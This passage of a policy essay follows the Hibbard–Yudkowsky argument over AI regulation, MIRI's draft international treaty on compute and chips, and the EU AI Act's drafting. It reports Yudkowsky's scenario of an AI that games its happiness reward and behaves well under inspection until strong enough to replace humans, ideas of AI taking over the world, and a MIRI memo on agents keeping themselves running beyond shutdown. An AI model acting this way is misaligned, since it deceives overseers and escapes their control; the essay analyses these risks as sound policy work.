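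Hibbard accepted the point about timing. He wrote that if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react, there was no need to worry about regulation because it would be too late. He expected a slow approach and wanted no regulation before a breakthrough, so a hard takeoff would defeat his plan even if its rules were perfect. Yudkowsky's plan was weak in a soft takeoff, because large companies and governments would have time to copy good ideas and outspend a small nonprofit, and being first to an insight would matter much less.

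Takeoff speed matters a great deal, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A legislature that took a hard takeoff seriously could act before the breakthrough, though neither man recommended this in 2003. Somebody also has to decide whether a given system might undergo a hard takeoff. If its builders decide, they can exempt themselves from politics by announcing that their machine is too dangerous for politicians to understand, or too harmless to need a licence. So far AI progress has looked more like Hibbard's picture, with several companies improving at similar rates over several years, but that doesn't show what will happen once AI systems do most of the research.

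### "Name one specific regulation"

Yudkowsky said that every other supporter of AI regulation had already failed the challenge of 26 May that led to Hibbard's draft. Hibbard had to name a rule that was specific enough to enforce and would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried it. The challenge was fair, because it is easy to call for "regulation" and people who agree on the word may want incompatible laws. Hibbard took three days to reply with his rule about human happiness. He first said that his case rested on the high probability of disaster without regulation and that he did not claim to know how to regulate.

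Yudkowsky raised his objection about drugs and mannequins the same day. He imagined an AI that increased its reward by killing everyone and replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", which would register as happy more reliably than any human being while using fewer resources.

The second part of the objection matters more for an inspector. The AI would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose if it tried. It would cure diseases and cheer up the lonely because those were the best ways to get smiles while it was weak. Officials could test it for years and get excellent results without learning what it would do once it became strong enough. Yudkowsky called this "A nice, invisible, silent kill".

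Hibbard replied that no intelligent machine would be so crude. It would build a model of the world in which happiness meant family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He offered himself as an example, saying he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because a machine may understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its reward program scores highly. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound, and the draft contained no step that would give a machine the same attachment.

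Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about it again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a new introduction to friendly AI to replace *Creating Friendly AI*. The new introduction, published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), criticised Hibbard by name. Yudkowsky said the problem applied generally to the methods Hibbard proposed. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem and was relying on examples such as primitive neural networks. Hibbard had a point about the examples, since later networks recognise faces far better than anything available in 2006. But better recognition doesn't remove the problem, because a very powerful machine can exploit even a small error in the reward.

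Hibbard's draft failed, at least as a guarantee, but he was a computer graphics specialist, and a professional drafter might have done better. Yudkowsky also came close to meeting his own challenge. In the same exchange he said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, which he wasn't, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture because it was "invariably fatal". An inspector could check compliance with that specific rule about as easily as with Hibbard's, and if Yudkowsky was right about the design, banning it would improve everyone's chances. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would achieve safety by eliminating intelligence.

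Regulators now have specific measures to propose. The Hoover Institution (2026) reports that legal obligations on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, took effect in the United States in 2026. These obligations are specific enough to enforce, but it is much harder to tell whether they reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which was always the hard part of Yudkowsky's challenge.

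### "No divine right of democracy"

In his messages of 29 May, Yudkowsky discussed the lawmakers as well as the draft. In an excerpt that Hibbard kept, Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that democracy gives people faith and an illusion of infallibility without making them infallible. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. People who felt they had the voters' indignation behind them, he argued, would not be humble enough "in the face of Nature" to survive the singularity.

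Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust "their elected representatives or the SIAI". He later added a note to the 2003 critique accusing SIAI of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". The debate reminded him of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He saw irony in movements that claim to serve humanity while looking down on ordinary humans, and wrote that they always cause misery when they get power.

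He linked to two messages as evidence, one by Yudkowsky and one by Samantha Atkins, a member of the SL4 list. Atkins had written on 21 May that most Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. She told Hibbard that his faith in the masses was "touching" but that they didn't deserve it. Yudkowsky signed his message as a research fellow of the institute, while Atkins signed only her first name. Her message is plainly contemptuous. Yudkowsky's is harsh about Congress and voters' indignation, but he was complaining about overconfidence, and in 2001 he had said something similar about review boards of "elderly but distinguished scientists".

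The comparison with Marxists is partly fair. Both groups expected a single transformation to remake the world, and both thought a few people understood it better than everyone else. But the Marxist parties that took power had armies and police, while SIAI was a small nonprofit that wanted to write software. Yudkowsky later pointed out that the first communist revolutionaries expected to make people happy and were mistaken about the facts. He used this to warn against programming any political system into an AI, but it is an equally good warning against trusting a small group that is sure its software will make people happy.

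### Did the institute mean to take over the world?

Hibbard returned to the subject in 2006, when he found that the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford, had no speaker in favour of regulation. James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, agreed that people had paid the idea too little attention. He suggested proposing moderate rules early, partly to head off calls for a complete ban. In his own message, Hibbard complained that SIAI apparently intended to create AI first, and that its AI would then "take over the world before governments have time to react". He thought this very unlikely. He made the same charge in a question he submitted for Yudkowsky that day.

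The 2001 text suggests that the accusation, though blunt, had some basis. Yudkowsky thought the first superintelligent friendly AI would probably become something like an operating system for the solar system, stepping in whenever anyone tried to abuse someone else. Each living person might then choose between staying on Earth and becoming a digital mind with a six-billionth share of the solar system. He presented this as speculation that might be completely wrong. He also insisted that the AI would make the decision rather than its programmers, if the facts and its moral principles led there. Hibbard's own plan ended with safe AIs taking over enforcement. Both men therefore expected machines to end up with great power, but they differed over who should authorise it.

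Yudkowsky had already said in 2003 that SIAI wouldn't impose its design on others, because nobody could force an unwilling team to build a friendly AI. SIAI would have to persuade the other teams or finish before them. He was still saying something similar a decade later. Notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), record him saying that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't particularly expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". His strategy was to find people who could map the theoretical problems, and money to pay them, which is far from seizing power but doesn't involve asking anyone's permission.

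### Competence and consent

These exchanges mix the claim that legislators are incompetent to judge AI designs with the claim that the public has no right to decide whether anyone should build the AI. Yudkowsky argued at length for the first, and Atkins came close to the second when she mocked the belief that "the real authority" belongs with the public at large. Hibbard treated both as contempt and mostly answered the first, pointing out that governments employ plenty of clever people.

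The first claim doesn't establish the second. A patient who can't tell a good surgical technique from a bad one can still refuse the operation, and a surgeon who operates anyway has wronged the patient even if everything goes well. Legislatures can also make decisions without mastering the technical details. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal about AI systems for the executive branch of the US government, accepts that Congress could not write a complete set of rules for an AI's behaviour. It suggests that Congress could instead judge each system as a whole, much as senators judge a nominee at a confirmation hearing. This would not solve the mannequin problem, since a dangerous AI might perform well under such a review, but it shows that a legislature can have the final say without writing the design rules.

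Even a fully competent SIAI might have needed consent, because its project would have exposed everyone to some risk of death and permanently changed everyone's life. A company doesn't need a vote to build a better telephone, since people can decline to buy one, but nobody could have opted out of SIAI's project. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a friendly AI represents the whole species and gives each person a choice, so it respects people's wishes better than any parliament. That would be a reason to welcome the AI once it worked, but it wouldn't give anyone a say over the risk of switching it on.

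Outsiders would also need some way to tell whether a group is competent. In the reply of 10 May, Yudkowsky called his theory "confessedly incomplete" and said he was alarmed not to have the full specification. This admission was honest, and a cautious public would want to hear it before giving its permission. A group that alone judges its own competence can make a fatal mistake in good faith, which is the kind of accident Yudkowsky feared from everyone else.

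The best argument for going ahead without consent applies in an emergency. If a reckless project were a week from launching a fatal AI and a safe one could stop it, waiting for Congress would be absurd. Yudkowsky's view of hard takeoff made the whole situation look a little like this. But SIAI was founded long before anyone was close to building such a machine, so it had years to ask for consent. Hibbard's remedy was also incomplete. Fewer than one in twenty of the people alive in 2003 lived in the United States, so a vote in Congress would not have been the consent of humanity, though it would have come much closer than the agreement of a mailing list.

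### Reform the institutions first

A third position came from a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, who thought that corporations and governments were already mildly superhuman and badly out of control. Corporations pursue profit and governments pursue a monopoly of force, and each success makes the next one easier. One of them would probably build AI first and would have little reason to do the much harder work of making the AI friendly. The commenter concluded that people who wanted a good outcome should fix elections, campaign finance, union rules and corporate governance.

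The writer accepted both Hibbard's point about owners and Yudkowsky's distrust of governments, but admitted to having favoured election reform before thinking about AI and told readers to discount the argument accordingly. The writer also conceded that a more democratic government wouldn't necessarily build a friendlier AI. Another commenter objected that the goals of corporations and governments are really those of the executives, major shareholders and officials who control them. On that view, reform means bringing their interests closer to those of the people they are supposed to represent. The first writer agreed.

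Changing how a country elects its legislature before asking the new legislature to regulate AI would take longer than Hibbard's plan, which was already too slow for a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky has argued that winning over a majority takes more than a lifetime of work, and that most movements achieve nothing. A group could pursue election reform and AI regulation at the same time, but the money it spent on election reform would not be available for AI.

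AI itself may make the repairs more urgent. *liberty by design*, a recent work on AI and democratic government, points out that corporations and governments currently depend on people to do their work. Once AI does that work, the public loses an unwritten check on them. A minister who gives an outrageous order today needs thousands of officials to carry it out, and some of them will refuse or talk to a newspaper. Hibbard was counting on such whistle-blowers when he wrote that nobody could hide an intelligent machine for long in an open society. A government that had replaced most of its staff with obedient AI would have far fewer potential whistle-blowers.

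## Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once challenged Hibbard to name one workable regulation. It spent most of the following years on the technical problem of making AI safe and concluded that nobody would solve it in time. In November 2025, it published a draft international agreement with fifteen articles.

The institute says that in 2000 its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It later spent several years building a community of people who worried about human extinction, then worked on the mathematical theory of agents, and in 2017 began a research programme with more engineering in it. In December 2020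 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed.

When ChatGPT came out two years later, some MIRI researchers were surprised by how capable the new models were, and began to think that a dangerous AI might need few further discoveries, or none. That left less time for alignment research, which they already considered too slow. But ChatGPT also led the public and policymakers to take the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. That December, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023)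 still described MIRI as a nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making AI safe. Within weeks he announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

MIRI thought that its new policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One staff member published a dissent arguing that the institute was better at research than at politics and should use its research to help regulators write safety standards. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical work.

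### A message without concessions

MIRI (2024) set out its communications strategy a few months later. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expects ordinary bargaining to weaken any bill until it is useless. It argues that legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children.

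Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, save up its credibility and stick to policies that respectable people discuss. MIRI declined, replying that plenty of other groups already bargain and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water down the message in public. It also thought that audiences can tell when somebody is manipulating them, and that a modest message could not persuade a government to take such a drastic step.

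MIRI's refusal to compromise is narrower than it sounds. It does ask for a partial measure, though it won't present that measure as sufficient. It wants governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the legal powers, international controls on computing and working procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they decided to. A government could adopt this without agreeing that AI will kill anyone.

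The blogger Scott Alexander has objected to a related strategy, which calls on companies, their employees and individual countries to stop work on superintelligence even if nobody else does. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the objection in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that some ways of campaigning for one make survival less likely if there is no pause. For example, an engineer who resigns from an AI company in protest may alarm the public but can no longer make that company more careful. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

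MIRI's draft agreement isn't unilateral, so Alexander's main criticism doesn't apply to it. But his worry about the fallback still applies to MIRI's message, because a senator who hears that only a worldwide halt will help may see little point in voting for a modest safety law. The off-switch partly answers this worry, since it would be useful to people who expect to need it only in an emergency.

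The strength of MIRI's case depends largely on how likely the catastrophe is. A commenter on MIRI's strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, against the more than 80% that he attributed to several people at the institute, and complained that their theory makes almost no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. He was reluctant to shut AI down because he expected it to be very good for people alive today. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by arguing that even a 10% risk would be intolerable. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, so most respondents put it lower. But even a 3% risk of killing everyone would be far above what regulators accept from a nuclear plant.

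### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

The largest change is that Yudkowsky no longer believes SIAI's original plan can work, which was for a small, careful team to build a friendly AI before somebody else built a fatal one. MIRI now writes on its website that its efforts failed to prevent the present emergency, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. MIRI (2025) described the book as the focus of its work that year.

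Yudkowsky has also dropped his claim that a ban would only stop careful researchers while chips kept improving. MIRI's draft treaty answers that objection by also restricting research into better chips and more efficient training. The lone hacker he feared in 2001 has become less plausible too, at least for now. Another commenter on MIRI's strategy pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write the first dangerous AI and had played down the importance of computing power. His mistake helps the treaty, because thousands of specialised chips are much easier to find than one clever program.

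Other beliefs did not change. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that there was nothing to fight over because an AI that nobody could control would serve nobody. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, makes the same point about states, none of which would gain by building a machine that then goes rogue. MIRI's complaint about compromise also reflects his low opinion of committees. The draft mostly calls for inspectors to count chips and operations, which they could do even if Yudkowsky was right in 2003 about how little officials understand. It never requires an official to judge whether an AI's values are good.

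His 2001 advice to get rid of nuclear weapons before trying to halt computing is harder to assess. The new draft borrows heavily from nuclear treaties, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, but these have only slowed the spread of the weapons. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel built them outside the treaty and that North Korea left it to do so. The world has survived having nine nuclear powers, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure to prevent it would be enough to cause human extinction.

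### Who would join, and who would decide

The draft starts with the United States and China, because their companies lead the field. Together they would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, review training runs and classify research day to day. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could take new steps only if both agreed.

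Other countries would join mainly to get AI chips. Members could buy the chips and use them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is a special case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections.

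Other members could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them, and any amendment that both council members approved would bind everybody. About a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China, so the draft would protect the other four-fifths without giving them a vote, which is odd if one takes Hibbard's complaint about consent seriously. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quick to respond and realistic about power. They also argue that the present course is far more dangerous to self-government, since an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a good reason to prefer the agreement to a race, but it doesn't explain why India should have less say than the United States or China.

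### Three training runs

Training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 must report it in advance and get approval, and runs above 10^24 are prohibited. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training (further training of an existing model). It is mainly meant to stop people from greatly improving the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025, many of which are free to download and could not be recalled.

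Suppose a university laboratory owns 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed. Each chip then does roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, which is Hibbard's limit for a whole machine, and all 16 do about 1.6 × 10^16. Multiplying that rate by the length of a run in seconds gives the run's size in operations.

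| Training run | Total operations | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days on 16 H100s | 4 × 10^21 | Permitted without a report |
| 30 days on 16 H100s | 4 × 10^22 | Monitored, and needs approval |
| 30 days on 1,600 H100s | 4 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

Before starting the 30-day run, the laboratory would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The laboratory could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model as it developed and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

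The ban starts at training runs about the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues describe such runs as near the state of the art for 2025, and they set the limit slightly lower to leave room for better methods. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had already used more than ten times the limit by 2025. People could keep running existing models, and the Technical Body could exempt specialised systems, such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

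A developer can make a run look smaller by choosing a convenient number format, which would have been a problem for a court applying Hibbard's rule. The draft closes this loophole by counting operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher.

### Finding and watching the chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

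The limit of 16 chips is linked to the training thresholds. A cluster of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the laboratory in the example could pass the lower threshold without inspectors noticing, but it would need two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that risk to make the larger training run impractical. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, since hardly any individual owns that many chips.

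Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility. China's own chip industry is growing, but this is less of a problem if China is a founding member.

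Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare results. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much more traffic between them than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips. Chips that securely report on their own use might make most inspections unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think this technology needs another two to five years of development.

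How well any of this would work depends heavily on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The legal limit is 16 chips, so a cluster could be well over the limit and still be hard to find.

### Why the draft bans research

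Counting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train the same AI with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 in five years. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would then take about 4 × 10^21, which the draft lets anyone use without a report. About a fifteenth of one H100 could do what a 16-chip cluster does today, and many home computers are more powerful than that. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

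The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across many scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. The Technical Body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

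Each country would need an agency to enforce the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had worked in restricted fields, track where they were employed and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Numbers this small make surveillance practical, though unpleasant for the researchers being watched. They concede that a handful of people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers could escape notice.

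The ban on research is probably both the most objectionable part of the plan and the most necessary. Scher and colleagues write that banning research is normally a bad idea and that they aren't excited about it. They cite the American law on nuclear secrets, which treats certain information as restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, but note that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates free speech.

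### What happens to a cheat

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

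If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the damage and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules would apply equally to countries that never signed.

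A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, which at first means the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of a suspected secret project on its own soil. Both governments would run their own verification with spies and satellites, and neither would need the council's permission to act on what it found. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore depend on intelligence and the threat of force. This may still deter cheating, as it did between nuclear powers, but an intelligence error could start a war.

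A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice if it surrendered or disabled its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Few governments would give up so much to leave. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and accepted sanctions in order to build a bomb. Their draft omits stronger options they mention, such as letting the United States and China each install a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips.

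### The 2003 challenge, applied to MIRI

Yudkowsky asked Hibbard for a rule that a government could enforce and that would improve the odds. MIRI's draft is far more specific than Hibbard's single sentence. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court couldn't use that definition, because nobody could safely test whether an AI met it, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft is much vaguer about research, where a committee would decide what to ban. One of the drafters admitted after publication that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

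The rules on large data centres look enforceable, at least where the host government cooperates, but those on small clusters and small research groups look doubtful. The draft also leaves a gap by mainly restricting training and letting people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because they judged in August 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance AI research themselves. They warn that supervising what a capable model does is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement signed now would need stronger controls on their use.

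Whether the draft would help depends on how fast its thresholds go out of date. Scher and colleagues, who published the agreement again in conference proceedings in July 2026, say that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could weaken it. The estimate of a threefold gain each year may be too low. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis on its blog suggesting that "catch-up" progress, the reduction in compute needed to match earlier models, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, one year without a research ban would use up most of the hundredfold gap between the thresholds for monitoring a run and forbidding it.

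The Director-General could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members agreed to it. A government that wanted to protect its own companies could withhold its agreement and wait. The draft passes Yudkowsky's test better than Hibbard's did if we assume both governments are frightened enough to want it to work, though Hibbard might have asked for the same assumption.

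### How the halt would end

The complaint that the plan has no clear exit comes mostly from people who also want to slow down. They favour a controlled takeoff, in which governments keep developing AI under strict supervision and use each new system, while they can still control it, to help solve alignment. They argue that a halt would hold back alignment research too, because researchers would lack better assistants and more advanced systems to experiment on. They also expect a long halt to break down. One critic reported that this often happened when he and others simulated one in war games. The world might then return to the race having learned little.

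Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including an alignment field with years of proven success, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. They leave the details open and say the halt could last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then let those enhanced humans attempt alignment.

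Defenders reply that the council could change the rules whenever researchers produced a convincing safety case, and that anything more exact would be guesswork today. They point out that MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually and would consider it a tragedy if that never happened. One defender added that a government laboratory could ask the council for more computing if it needed it for safety research.

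The reply is partly fair, since nobody in 2026 can specify the tests that a safe superintelligence would have to pass. But an exit that requires two rivals to agree is unreliable. Either could prolong the halt by refusing to admit that the conditions had been met, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed. The critics also have to assume that AI capable of helping with alignment would still be safe enough to use, which MIRI doubts. Most of the dispute over the exit seems to come from this disagreement about how hard alignment is and how early AI becomes dangerous.

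### Political will in the autumn of 2026

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and lists things that might change it, such as a near miss or a surge of public support. It imagines the United States and China starting with a joint promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids. They would then open secure lines between officials, warn each other of large training runs and test ways of checking compliance before agreeing on binding limits. MIRI will therefore accept small steps, as long as nobody mistakes them for the final goal. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 would come near the beginning of that sequence.

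MIRI's statements that autumn were more hopeful than its announcement of early 2024. In a post that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI, Aaron Scher, one of the draft's four authors, wrote that the danger had become known in the policy world only recently, after more than two decades of warnings. Another post declares that the global conversation on AI has begun. It cites Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic, a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue, and calls by chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI had hoped that events of this kind would change minds, though calling for a slowdown does not commit a chief executive to letting Chinese inspectors into data centres.

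MIRI also published a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. This is evidence against the claim that China would never negotiate, but China could praise cooperation and still refuse American inspectors. In another memo, MIRI warns that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so people could not shut them down. If that is right, the off-switch that MIRI requested in 2024 will work only if governments install it before agents gain this ability.

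## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law in 27 countries, whereas MIRI's draft treaty has no signatories. Most governments have issued ethics guidelines and recommendations rather than binding rules, as Smuha points out in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. It covers narrow programs and general models, so it is a good test of Yudkowsky's prediction that legislators would write only unworkable rules.

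### What the Act forbids and requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists social scoring, manipulative techniques, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, with some exceptions. Other uses, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who can borrow money, or pricing life insurance, are legal but "high-risk". The makers of these systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep records, and make sure a person can oversee the results.

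General-purpose models have separate rules because the same model can be used to write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

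| Part of the Act | Applies from | Largest fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Models with systemic risk | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |

A model belongs in the last row if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Hibbard's draft had no procedure for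 updating N.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training. A developer that crosses the EU threshold takes on extra duties but may continue training. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,600 H100s would reach it in about ten weeks.

### How general-purpose models came to be covered

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which left no obvious place for a system without one. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) explained the problem using two image-recognition programs as examples. One finds signs of skin cancer and the other finds potholes, so each has one intended purpose, and a program that did both would have two. A large language model has more uses than its developer could list, including some the developer never intended.

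In late 2021 Slovenia was chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Slovenia added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft Act that left most of the responsibility with whoever adapted one to a high-risk use. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to put more of it on the original developer, who would have to assess foreseeable misuse, watch for new risks and pass an outside assessment before release. FLI argued that small European firms would otherwise have to vouch for American models they could not inspect. It also warned of extremist content, bias and leaks of personal data.

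FLI's paper does not mention human extinction. MIRI would probably call that watering down the message, but the paper gave legislators reasons they already accepted, and it made allies easier to find. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that ten civil society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for obligations on the developers of general-purpose systems. In 2023 the AI Now Institute and others published a brief against exempting these systems. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of people who worry about extinction, was one of its lead authors, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it.

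It is hard to say how much credit FLI deserves for the result. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The position included general-purpose systems, and the governments must have drafted most of the text before the public had heard of ChatGPT, which had come out only six days earlier. ChatGPT's success then made it much harder to leave such systems out. Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023, with duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products.

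### What companies and governments opposed in 2023

In a 2022 document that *TIME* published in June 2023, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Also in June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. The French company Mistral, which was building its own models, argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models.

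In November the French, German and Italian governments took up much of this argument. Their joint paper opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would publish a card describing each model's abilities and limits. France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, a smaller developer in Heidelberg. Parliament's officials walked out of a negotiating meeting that month, and for a few weeks the dispute seemed as though it might stop the whole Act from passing.

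FLI was arguing for stricter rules. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) had asked in *FLI Position Paper* for a law that would also cover systems able to act and plan, because they thought the negotiators were too focused on ChatGPT. Their request looks prescient after the incidents of 2026. In December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that gave FLI some of what it wanted.

| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
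|---|---|
| Duties for the original developers of general-purpose AI | Duties for all of them, with some relief for open-source models |
| The same duties for every general-purpose system | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | The developer's own assessment, which officials may check |
| Checks on who the customers are and what they do | No such requirement |
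| No exemption for developers who merely forbid high-risk uses | Duties that apply whatever the terms of use forbid |
| A new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

FLI's most important loss is the lack of outside assessment. Brakel and Uuk had warned that companies policing themselves would not protect the public, but developers still do most of the assessing. The French and German governments got their code of conduct, but it is backed by legal duties and fines. Industry weakened the rules for general-purpose models but did not keep those models out of the law, so regulatory capture only partly describes the outcome.

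### The Code of Practice

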